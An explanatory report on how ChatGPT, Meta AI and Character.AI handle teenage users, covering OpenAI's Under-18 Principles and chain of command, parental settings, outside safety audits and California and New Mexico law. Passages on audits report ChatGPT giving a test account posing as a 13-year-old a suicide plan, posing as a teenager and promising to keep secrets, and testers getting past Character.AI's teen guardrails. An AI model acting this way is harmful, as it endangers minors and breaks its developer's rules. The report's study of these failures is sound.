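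Ersoz and colleagues suggest that when ChatGPT shows a child a warning or softens an answer, the parent should get a short summary that protects the child's privacy. Adding the gist of the advice to that summary could be a compromise. In the bullying example, it might read "asked about trouble at school; the assistant suggested telling a parent". The boy's mother could then judge the advice without reading his words, although she would also learn about the trouble before he had decided to tell her.

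The arguments for privacy are weakest after a teenager's death, because a hostile parent can no longer harm the teenager, though the chat logs may also contain friends' secrets. Juliana Peralta's parents recovered 300 pages of her Character.AI conversations after she died and sued the company in Colorado. Other families have had to go to court to get chat logs, and Burtell and Thayer want the law to guarantee parents access without a lawsuit.

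## Who decides what the chatbot says to a teenager

The companies write the rules for what their chatbots tell teenagers, and parents can adjust very few of them. ChatGPT lets a parent with a linked account turn off one content filter, Meta's apps let a supervising parent choose a stricter setting, and Character.AI gives parents no say. None of the three lets a parent tell the chatbot what to teach a child about sex, religion or politics.

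### How a company shapes an answer

Suppose a fifteen-year-old swimmer asks ChatGPT how to lose five kilos before a competition. OpenAI influences the answer in several ways. It trained the model on a vast amount of text, then trained it further towards the behaviour it describes in the Model Spec. It can add system messages, instructions that the swimmer doesn't normally see, and it can signal to the model that the Under-18 Principles apply to her conversation. Separate software may also check her question or the answer and block it.

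The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and harmful advice on dieting. The swimmer therefore gets much the same model as an adult, with extra instructions and checks.

A teenage girl also influences ChatGPT's answer through her question, the details it has saved about her and any preferences she has set. Her mother can turn off memory, make new chats start in Study Mode or switch off the sensitive-content filter. But her mother can't add an instruction never to discuss the girl's weight, even if the girl has recovered from an eating disorder.

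### Where parents stand in OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from, so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. It calls this ranking the chain of command. In the edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* from 18 December 2025, the levels run from strongest to weakest:

1. Root rules are fixed. Nobody can override them in a conversation, and OpenAI's own system messages can't either.
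2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from businesses that build their own apps on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for instance, also gets the swearing.

Parents have no level of authority of their own. If a father picks up his son's phone and types that ChatGPT must not discuss dating, the model should treat this as a user instruction. The boy can cancel it in his next message, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If the boy pastes in a letter from his father, the model should treat it as quoted text and need not obey it, because quoted text and web pages have no authority of their own.

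OpenAI wants the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and a parent could count as a third party. But the model would have to guess what that parent wants.

The Under-18 Principles mention parents as people a teenager can turn to. When ChatGPT declines a request, it should suggest involving a trusted adult or a professional, and OpenAI lists parents alongside guardians, educators, counsellors and helplines.

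OpenAI placed the Under-18 Principles at root level in its Model Spec, so neither teenagers nor parents can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that most of the rest of the spec consists of defaults that users can change. One of these defaults is objectivity, which a user can set aside with an explicit instruction. A sixteen-year-old who asks for the Catholic case against leaving the Church, or the atheist case for leaving it, should therefore get that argument.

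In the same post, OpenAI says it leaves so much to users because training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That makes sense for adults, who can choose their own outlook, but on a teenager's account it leaves the choice to the teenager. Parents who think the choice is theirs until the child is 18 will see that as OpenAI taking a side.

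### The Under-18 Principles

Before OpenAI published these rules, it had already decided to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, as Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wanted adults to have as much freedom as possible without causing harm. For example, ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks it to and help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but it should do neither for a teenager. Altman acknowledged that not everyone would agree, but he did not suggest that parents could choose a different ranking for their own child.

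Three months later, in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company announced four commitments:

- Put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with another goal such as intellectual freedom.
- Promote real-world support by pointing teenagers towards family, friends and local professionals.
- Treat teens like teens, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
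- Be transparent about what the chatbot can do, and remind teenagers that it isn't human.

More concrete rules follow from these. The table compares some of them with the rules for all users, as they stood in December 2025.

| Subject | Rule for all users | What OpenAI adds or stresses for ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | No romanticising and no instructions | The limit also holds in fiction, history and education |
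| Romance | No role-play that could undermine real-life relationships | No immersive romantic role-play, and no pairing of the chatbot with the teenager |
| Sex and violence | Limits on gore and explicit detail | No first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is mild |
| Dangerous activities | No practical instructions for harmful or unlawful acts | Also covers risky stunts and other things that may be legal for adults |
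| Body image and eating | No encouragement of unhealthy eating | No critiques of appearance and no restrictive diets, including some that adults may ask about |
| Secrets | A balance between safety and autonomy | No advice on hiding unsafe behaviour from trusted caregivers |

Altman had written that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even for creative writing, but the written rule is looser and forbids only romanticising suicide or giving instructions for it. A student could presumably still ask why Juliet kills herself. The fifteen-year-old who writes horror stories could also get a murder scene without much gore, but ChatGPT shouldn't play the murderer while he plays the victim.

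The rule on secrets deals most directly with parents. Under it, ChatGPT should not teach a teenager to hide "communications, symptoms, or supplies related to unsafe behavior". How the rule applies depends on what counts as unsafe. It clearly covers laxatives hidden by a girl with bulimia, but contraceptive pills are harder to classify. A doctor might say the pills make a sixteen-year-old girl safer, while her parents might say that having sex at that age is the unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's rule doesn't settle the question, so it is left to the model, which has no information about what her parents believe.

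In August 2026 OpenAI added rules about how ChatGPT relates to teenagers. It should avoid romantic wording, and it shouldn't encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or can feel anything. According to the institute, the new text also bars ChatGPT from implying that it has a body "through physical behaviors or presence". If a lonely fourteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that he loves it, it can answer kindly, but it shouldn't say that it loves him too or write that it is giving him a hug.

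Few parents would object to these rules, but the rules still convey the view that a teenager should rely on people more than on a chatbot, and that those people normally include the teenager's parents.

The Under-18 Principles have no specific rule for the sixteen-year-old who no longer wants to go to church, so ChatGPT would have to work from its general defaults. It would probably lay out several views, avoid telling her what to believe and suggest that she talk to her parents. A devout family might welcome that suggestion but still object to the even-handedness, since they don't regard leaving the faith as one reasonable option among several.

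### What "Reduce sensitive content" lets a parent change

This filter is the only parental setting on ChatGPT that directly affects what the chatbot refuses or softens. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, it makes answers more cautious on graphic violence; risky viral challenges; sexual, romantic or violent role-play; and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The list ends with "other sensitive or age-inappropriate content", which the page doesn't define.

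ChatGPT's content filter is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off, though a parent whose account is linked to theirs may be able to. Parents who think the standard protections are too weak can't choose a stricter level.

One switch also covers every subject on the list. A mother who trusts her son with violent stories but worries about his eating can't relax the limits on violence while keeping those on eating.

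Turning the filter off may change less than a parent expects. The account stays in the teen version, and OpenAI says that its other teen protections may still apply. Most subjects on the filter's list also appear in the Under-18 Principles, which a parent can't override, so first-person violent role-play, for example, should remain off-limits. The switch seems to remove only the extra caution that the filter adds to these fixed rules. OpenAI gives no examples of answers with the filter on and off, so parents can't tell in advance what they are allowing.

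When OpenAI introduced the filter in 2025, it said it had based the safeguards on a review of research into how teenagers differ from adults. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) gives other companies similar definitions, in policies on subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and romantic role-play. Each policy is a prompt in ordinary language, which a separate model uses to classify whether a piece of text breaks the policy.

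OpenAI encourages developers to adapt these policies to their own products. A developer could, for example, add a sentence that allows clear information about contraception, or one that sends all such questions to a parent. Letting parents write part of a filter also seems technically possible, but running separate filters for millions of families may be much harder than running one for a single app. OpenAI also says the published policies don't include all of its internal ones. For now, a developer has more say over the teen filter in its own app than a parent has over ChatGPT's.

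In ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe*, OpenAI claims that its principles "give families meaningful control". This claim is easier to defend for quiet hours than for content, where parents have only a single switch.

### Meta's film-rating standard and Character.AI's teen model

In October 2025 Meta tried to offer parents a familiar standard by announcing that its AIs shouldn't give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film. The American PG-13 rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic talk with children. The Motion Picture Association, which runs the film ratings, objected that it had no part in Meta's system. Meta now labels its default level "13+".

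A film rating gives parents a rough idea of how much swearing, nudity and violence to expect. It is much less useful for judging a chatbot's advice, which can harm a teenager without being explicit. A chatbot that follows a PG-13 standard could still tell a fourteen-year-old to stop confiding in his parents. It might also refuse to explain in detail how to put on a condom, because such a scene would be unusual in a PG-13 film, even though a school nurse would explain it.

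Parents can only make the rules stricter on Meta AI, by choosing Limited Content, and can only make them looser on ChatGPT.

Character.AI instead announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. The company aimed to steer this model away from sensitive and suggestive replies, and gave teenagers fewer characters to choose from. Parents couldn't adjust the model or move a child to the adult one. The teen model mattered much less once the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

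It isn't clear that the model had worked well. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment, in which testers easily got around Character.AI's teen-specific guardrails. That finding shows what a determined tester could do, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager met unsuitable material without trying.

### Who can write standing instructions

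ChatGPT's custom instructions feature lets users write standing instructions, which apply to every conversation until someone changes them. The institute says it left custom instructions empty on its teen test accounts, which suggests that teenagers can use the feature. OpenAI's list of parental settings includes nothing similar for parents.

Torney and Radesky found that a teenager on a linked account, with parental controls active, could make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. They thought this might conflict with the rules against emotional dependence, because a warm voice can affect a teenager even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings. Parents have no setting for warmth, so a parent who wants a less warm ChatGPT has to persuade the teenager to change it.

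He could also write the instructions himself while holding her phone. Nothing in the parental settings would stop her from deleting them that evening.

Meta's parental supervision tools don't let parents write instructions for the assistant. Character.AI has no parental settings, and its users have always been able to pick a persona with the outlook they want. On both services, teenagers have had more influence than their parents over the values in the conversation.

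### Two families with opposite wishes

The Carters, who are religiously conservative, want a chatbot to refer their fifteen-year-old daughter to them when she asks about sex. If it must answer, they want it to teach that sex belongs in marriage. The Lanes also have a fifteen-year-old daughter, but they want her to get frank answers about contraception, consent and infections because they know she won't ask them everything.

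The Carters find ChatGPT's sensitive-content filter already on. The filter's published list includes sexual role-play but not factual questions about contraception, so ChatGPT would probably answer one from their daughter. It might also suggest that she talk to a parent or a doctor. The answer would be a calm medical explanation with no mention of marriage, and the Carters have no setting to change that. Their daughter could ask ChatGPT to explain their church's teaching if she wanted to hear it.

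The Lanes can turn the filter off. The chatbot's answers to their daughter may then become less guarded, but the Under-18 Principles still limit explicit sexual detail, even in educational discussions. The Lanes also have to accept less caution about gore, risky challenges and extreme dieting, which they didn't ask for.

Meta gives the Carters more control than ChatGPT does, because they can choose Limited Content. The assistant may then decline their daughter's question, but it may also decline questions the Carters would be happy for it to answer. It won't teach their view of marriage either way. The Lanes have nothing to choose, because the default is already the looser of the two levels.

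Character.AI doesn't let either family's daughter have open-ended chats with its characters, and neither family can change that. The Carters may be relieved. The Lanes probably don't mind much, since a character playing a boyfriend isn't a good source of advice about contraception.

Both families could instead talk to their daughters about what the chatbot tells them, but neither can do much to change what it says. The settings help least with the Carters' wish about marriage.

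### Who helped to write the rules

OpenAI consulted professionals more than parents. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, but nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that the association could block a rule. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said in the announcement that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. ChatGPT requires less parental involvement than he recommends, since a teenager can use it without linking their account to a parent's.

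In October 2025 OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose work has informed its guidance on parental controls and alerts. A network of physicians advises the company on recognising distress. OpenAI took input from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, an organisation that works on children and AI, on the filter definitions it released in March 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to the whole public and not only to parents, also had some input into the original parental controls.

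OpenAI makes the final decisions. The company says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that dozens have written parts of it. Staff from different departments then approve the updates. For an earlier edition, OpenAI ran pilot studies that asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave. But it has not described a panel of parents with a say over the Under-18 Principles, and a parent who dislikes one of them can only send feedback, as any outsider can.

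Meta said that thousands of parents rated Instagram posts for suitability while it developed the 13+ standard, a more direct role than OpenAI has described for parents. Those ratings don't show whether the parents would approve of the assistant's answers, because deciding whether a photo suits a fourteen-year-old is quite different from judging advice about a quarrel with his mother.

Common Sense Media's involvement also shows that a consulted organisation can guarantee little. It helped OpenAI with the definitions in March 2026, but seven months later its institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

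### Whether the chatbots follow the rules

Parents can learn from written rules how a company intends its chatbot to behave, but OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec. This is because the company usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead, training can fall behind, and no training can cover every situation.

In August 2025, before the parental controls were introduced, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that ChatGPT had given harmful advice in response to more than half of 1,200 prompts from researchers posing as 13-year-olds, according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*. ChatGPT gave one of the fake teenagers a suicide plan and notes after 72 minutes. The station's own reporters got more mixed results. ChatGPT explained the effects of alcohol and drugs to them with warnings attached, but it flagged their request for a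 suicide letter and gave a crisis line.

OpenAI has since begun publishing tests based on its rules for teenagers. In August 2026 it announced that its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, would include results on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The tests use difficult cases and measure answers against OpenAI's own standards. A high score would therefore mean that ChatGPT usually does what OpenAI wants, which may not be what the Carters want. OpenAI included no scores in the announcement.

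An older system card shows why such scores need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, scores rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health, where higher is better. These gains are large, but the tests weren't specific to teenagers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

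The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment is the most detailed outside test of the teen rules. The institute compared ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens by running more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and half between 25 August and 28 September. The set included 390 different mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource.

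ChatGPT followed some of the rules, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that it also declined to name a minimum number of calories for one test account. When another account described a missed period, near-fainting and a fluttering heart after purging, it treated the symptoms as dangerous and told the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The institute praised these answers and said they followed the Under-18 Principles closely.

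Referrals got worse after the launch, though. Across answers to the 201 prompts that called for one, the share with a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that pointed to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. Even counting any kind of resource, ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists had wanted.

The launch may not have caused the decline. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, as the institute points out. ChatGPT's messages had also become about half as long, and a shorter answer may have less room for a phone number. The institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, although it should be fairly easy to judge whether an answer contains a hotline number.

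ChatGPT also sometimes broke the August rules on friendship. Leong (2026) reports in *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit* that ChatGPT sometimes answered as though it were another teenager when testers asked whether it was dating someone else or what it thought of people at the gym. In several cases it also promised to keep a teenager's secrets. The rules were only weeks old, and OpenAI writes the Model Spec well in advance, so the model may not yet have had much training on them. The launch announcement gave parents no reason to expect this delay.

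An OpenAI spokesperson told Marketplace that the assessment didn't accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice, or what experts think about AI's role in supporting teenagers (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). OpenAI's objection about the timing of the tests could explain missing alerts, but it explains the missing referrals less well, because ChatGPT should refer a teenager in crisis to help whether or not a parent has linked an account.

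There is less evidence about Meta. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but couldn't safely deal with the full range of mental-health conditions. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists Meta AI as an unacceptable risk. The mental-health report came out almost a year before Meta extended supervision to the Meta AI app, so it can't show whether Limited Content makes Meta AI's answers safer.

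### Political and moral leanings in the default answers

Safety tests reveal little about the values the Carters care about. A chatbot could refer every suicidal teenager to a hotline and still favour one side on abortion. Studies of models' political and moral answers are more relevant to those values, but they have mostly dealt with adults.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People saw nearly all of the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed, so a conservative parent who suspects a slant holds a common view. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study measured readers' perceptions, so a model could seem slanted because it left out a popular argument or because it reported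 an unpopular fact.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of its own models for political bias, using its own definition of bias and about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed some bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is so low partly because most people aren't asking about politics, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer a teenager's heated question about immigration.

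Moral advice raises a different problem, because the answer can depend on the wording. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose the sixteen-year-old asks whether she should tell her parents that she has stopped believing. A model with this tendency might say no. If she asked instead whether she should keep it from them, the same model might also say no, which would mean advising her to tell them.

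The researchers tested older models, and OpenAI may have reduced the problem since. None of these three studies used teen accounts, where the Under-18 Principles might make the chatbot more likely to encourage teenagers to involve their family. A useful test would be to ask the same questions about faith, sex and politics from adult and teen accounts, with the sensitive-content filter on and off, and have parents with different beliefs judge the answers.

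## What California's companion-chatbot law and later rules require

California's first law on companion chatbots put duties on the companies but gave parents no new powers. A second law, signed in September 2026, requires companies to offer parental controls, mainly over how long a teenager uses a chatbot and which functions they can use. Neither law lets parents decide what the chatbot says.

### SB 243

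Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes:

- bots that serve only for customer service, a company's own operations, research, technical help or similar work
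- video-game bots that can talk only about the game
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to stir emotions.

The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT and Meta AI as well as Character.AI.

Companies owe some duties to users of every age. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. The company may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Megan Garcia had asked in her lawsuit for a warning to parents, but this notice goes to the user.

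A company has three more duties if it knows that a user is a minor:

- tell the user that they are talking to AI
- remind the user, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

These requirements are modest. Going by OpenAI's usage figures, hardly any teenagers would see a reminder that came every three hours. The sexual-content rule covers sexual images and directly urging minors to engage in sexual conduct, so a sexually explicit written role-play might not break it.

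The law is also weaker because its extra duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. If OpenAI's software estimates that a user is 16, it's unclear whether OpenAI knows this. A company that never tries to find out users' ages may have no extra duties to a 15-year-old who claims to be 30.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data, but it won't include how often companies alerted parents, because SB 243 doesn't require such alerts.

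Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue. They can ask for a court order, legal fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A fifteen-year-old who could show she was injured because a company failed to send her 40 required reminders could recover at least $40,000 if the court counted each missed reminder as a violation.

SB 243 does not give parents any settings to control the chatbot, such as a way to turn it off at night. It also gives them no way to see the conversations and no right to refuse consent.

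### The veto of AB 1064

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. An official analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), lists what the chatbot must not do:

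- encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offer therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discourage a child from seeking help
- encourage a child to harm others or break the law
- have erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a child
- put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
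- put keeping a child engaged ahead of these safeguards.

Newsom wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely. Industry opponents gave the example of weight-loss tips, which may help most people who ask for them but encourage a teenager with an eating disorder. The model has no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentions it.

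The words "foreseeably capable" made Newsom's concern reasonable. Outside testers keep finding failures in these chatbots, so any company can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes fail. A court might have read the test less strictly, but a company that offered its chatbot to teenagers would have risked a strict reading.

The clause about beliefs would also have affected control over values. Critics said it would make companies and regulators judge what is factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Opponents gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. A religious sixteen-year-old who asks whether a miracle really happened is a harder case. If the chatbot agreed with her, a regulator might say it had put her beliefs ahead of accuracy, even if her parents wanted that answer.

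The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), where its chief executive, James Steyer, called the decision "deeply disappointing". Lobbying may help explain the veto, but blaming it doesn't answer Newsom's objection. Supporters had made a better argument while the bill was before the legislature. They pointed out that Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed it to the most urgent and harmful uses, but the narrower bill kept the "foreseeably capable" test.

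### The ballot measure

Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026, but OpenAI and Common Sense Media first planned to put rival proposals to voters. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's proposal largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added new bans. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

The joint measure would have let parents monitor and limit a child's chatbot use and required companies to send parents alerts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). Companies would also have needed a parent's consent to share a child's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

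Some child-safety advocates opposed the ballot measure. One told LAist that if voters approved it, the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote, so lawmakers would struggle to respond to new dangers. The measure's backers needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the ballot. It doesn't appear to have reached voters in November 2026, and both organisations supported a bill in the legislature instead.

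### Adam's Law

Two bills proposed parental controls. AB 2023, by Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, was before a state senate committee in June 2026. Newsom signed the other, SB 1119, into law on 10 September. Its sponsors included Bauer-Kahan and Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

Lawmakers named SB 1119 Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

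The law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. Companies must determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections for children, so they can no longer avoid their duties by not asking users' ages. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. The table compares them with ChatGPT's settings for teenagers in late November 2026.

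| Function | Default under Adam's Law | ChatGPT's default |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between conversations | Off, with some different rules from age 16 | On where available |
| Push notifications | Off | No parental setting |
| Continuous use | One hour at most | No limit |
| Total use in a day | Two hours at most | No limit |

These defaults give teenagers a stronger reason to link their account to a parent's than OpenAI's current rules do. If a fifteen-year-old wants to study with ChatGPT for three hours on a Saturday, he will need a parent to raise the limit. The limit should return if he later unlinks the account. A teenager whose parents won't take part has to keep the defaults.

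Most teenagers may never reach the time limit, judging by OpenAI's figures for average use. The memory default will affect many more of them.

Companies must also let parents shut off access completely for a child under 16 and must promote the parental controls. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) adds that companies must undergo independent child-safety audits and notify parents when a child disables safety settings. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether alerts reach parents on time, which an audit could check.

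Accounts of the law differ on when companies must alert parents. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* says they must do so when young users show signs of emotional distress. The National Law Review describes a requirement to act on a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, which is a much higher threshold. If it applies to alerts, parents may not be told about a teenager who has been miserable for months but hasn't threatened self-harm.

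The state and the companies still control content. A company must assess its chatbot's risks and take steps to reduce them, but the required parental controls don't let parents choose which subjects the chatbot may discuss. An official analysis of the other bill, the California Legislature's *AB 2023 (Wicks)*, lists health advice among the things a chatbot should not give a child. Such a rule could have blocked the frank answers about contraception that the Lanes want for their daughter, depending on how companies applied it.

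Adam's Law doesn't require companies to serve teenagers. Character.AI could keep them out of open-ended chat even if their parents wanted to allow it, so the law doesn't help the mother who read her daughter's fantasy saga. Other companies may even exclude minors to avoid the cost of audits and risk assessments.

California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, unless they set a later date. AB 2023 would have given companies until 1 July 2027 to meet its main duties.

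### The New Mexico judgment against Meta

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots, even with a parent's permission. Meta must also prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

The order is part of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), in a case the state's attorney general brought in 2023. A jury had already found that Meta broke a consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the penalty at $375 million. Biedscheid then decided that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning they harmed the community as a whole. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to follow his rules for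 five years.

Very little of the judgment concerns chatbots. Biedscheid cites an expert's testimony that adults and teenagers can misuse them to create sexualised interactions, but he gives no figure for how often that happens. He criticises Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people used the chatbots in ways it hadn't intended, and writes that the company should have expected it.

The judge also limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram, leaving out WhatsApp because he found that it did not contribute to the nuisance. WhatsApp offers Meta AI too, so a teenager may be able to use the assistant there without the orders' protection.

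Biedscheid left some other features to parents, who must consent before a teenager can change default safety settings, such as a private account, or make the number of likes on posts visible. He reasoned that defaults, parental consent and education can reduce harm without changing content in ways that might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

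That reasoning makes parental controls attractive to a court, which can use them to let parents decide without telling the company what to publish. But the chatbot order restricts what Meta's software may write, and Biedscheid didn't explain how that fits with the First Amendment. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle, because a chatbot's replies are arguably Meta's own. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech, so an appeals court could examine the order closely.

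The judge required Meta to limit teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, an average of three hours a day, and gave parents no say over total time. The multistate settlement that Meta announced the same month has a lower limit, but a parent can lift it.

Biedscheid agreed that parents share responsibility for keeping children safe, but wrote that Meta's platforms create the need for protection and that Meta had made parents' job harder by failing to give them accurate, accessible information. He ordered Meta to pay for a campaign in New Mexico to publicise the risks and the parental controls. He didn't assess how well Meta's supervision tools work.

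The judgment records no argument from Meta based on parents' rights. Meta relied on Section 230, among other defences, and argued that many other factors affect teenagers' mental health. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

### Duties, parental powers and bans

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Some leave decisions about teenagers' chatbot use to the developer or the state, while others leave them to parents.

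SB 243 places a duty on the developer, which must have a self-harm protocol whether or not a parent knows about the chatbot. New York had already passed a companion-chatbot law, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections specifically for minors.

The federal CHATBOT Act would give parents more power. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026, and it was still a bill in August. According to Ambrose, parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. These controls mostly cover access, and none would let the Carters have a chatbot teach their view of marriage.

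For four years, California's SB 867 bans companies from making or selling toys with chatbots in them for children under 16. Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law. The ban also restricts parents. A father who has tested a talking robot and thinks it would help his shy thirteen-year-old can't legally buy it from a shop in California, even though the boy is old enough to use ChatGPT.

| Measure | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
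|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | The state sets the duties, and developers work out how to meet them | In force since January 2026, but Adam's Law replaces the duties towards minors |
| AB 1064 | The state would have barred chatbots that failed its test | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Adam's Law | Parents can change limits on time, memory and notifications, while the state and developers control content | Signed in September 2026 |
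| New Mexico judgment | The court bans romantic chatbot talk, and parents decide on some other settings | Ordered in August 2026 for five years |
| CHATBOT Act | Parents would control time limits, privacy, rewards and notifications | Introduced in April 2026 |
| SB 867 | The state bans the toys | Signed in September 2026 |

### The argument for parental controls over bans

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that lawmakers should rely on parental controls more than on bans. Families treat technology differently and children have different needs, so no single restriction can suit them all. Ambrose also warns that bans would cut children off from useful tools and that differing state laws would burden companies without protecting children much.

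Ambrose wants phones and computers to offer a "trustworthy child flag" as an alternative to checking everyone's age. A parent could set it once, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for it and block the child from that material. This would address a weakness in OpenAI's system, which gives parents no way to provide their child's date of birth. But the flag would be optional, so it wouldn't protect children whose parents never set it.

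Child-safety advocates have argued that parents can't manage these risks alone, though they weren't replying to Ambrose directly. The coalition behind AB 1064 wrote that the harm comes from companies' deliberate design choices that exploit children's tendency to treat a human-like machine as a person. Limiting a teenager's time with a chatbot doesn't change its design. At the signing of Adam's Law, Maria Raine said that many parents "did not understand the dangers" when her son was using ChatGPT.

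Her point is a serious objection to any system that relies on parents to act, but it isn't a reason against offering the controls as well. Ambrose also accepts that developers should have some duties, including following rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

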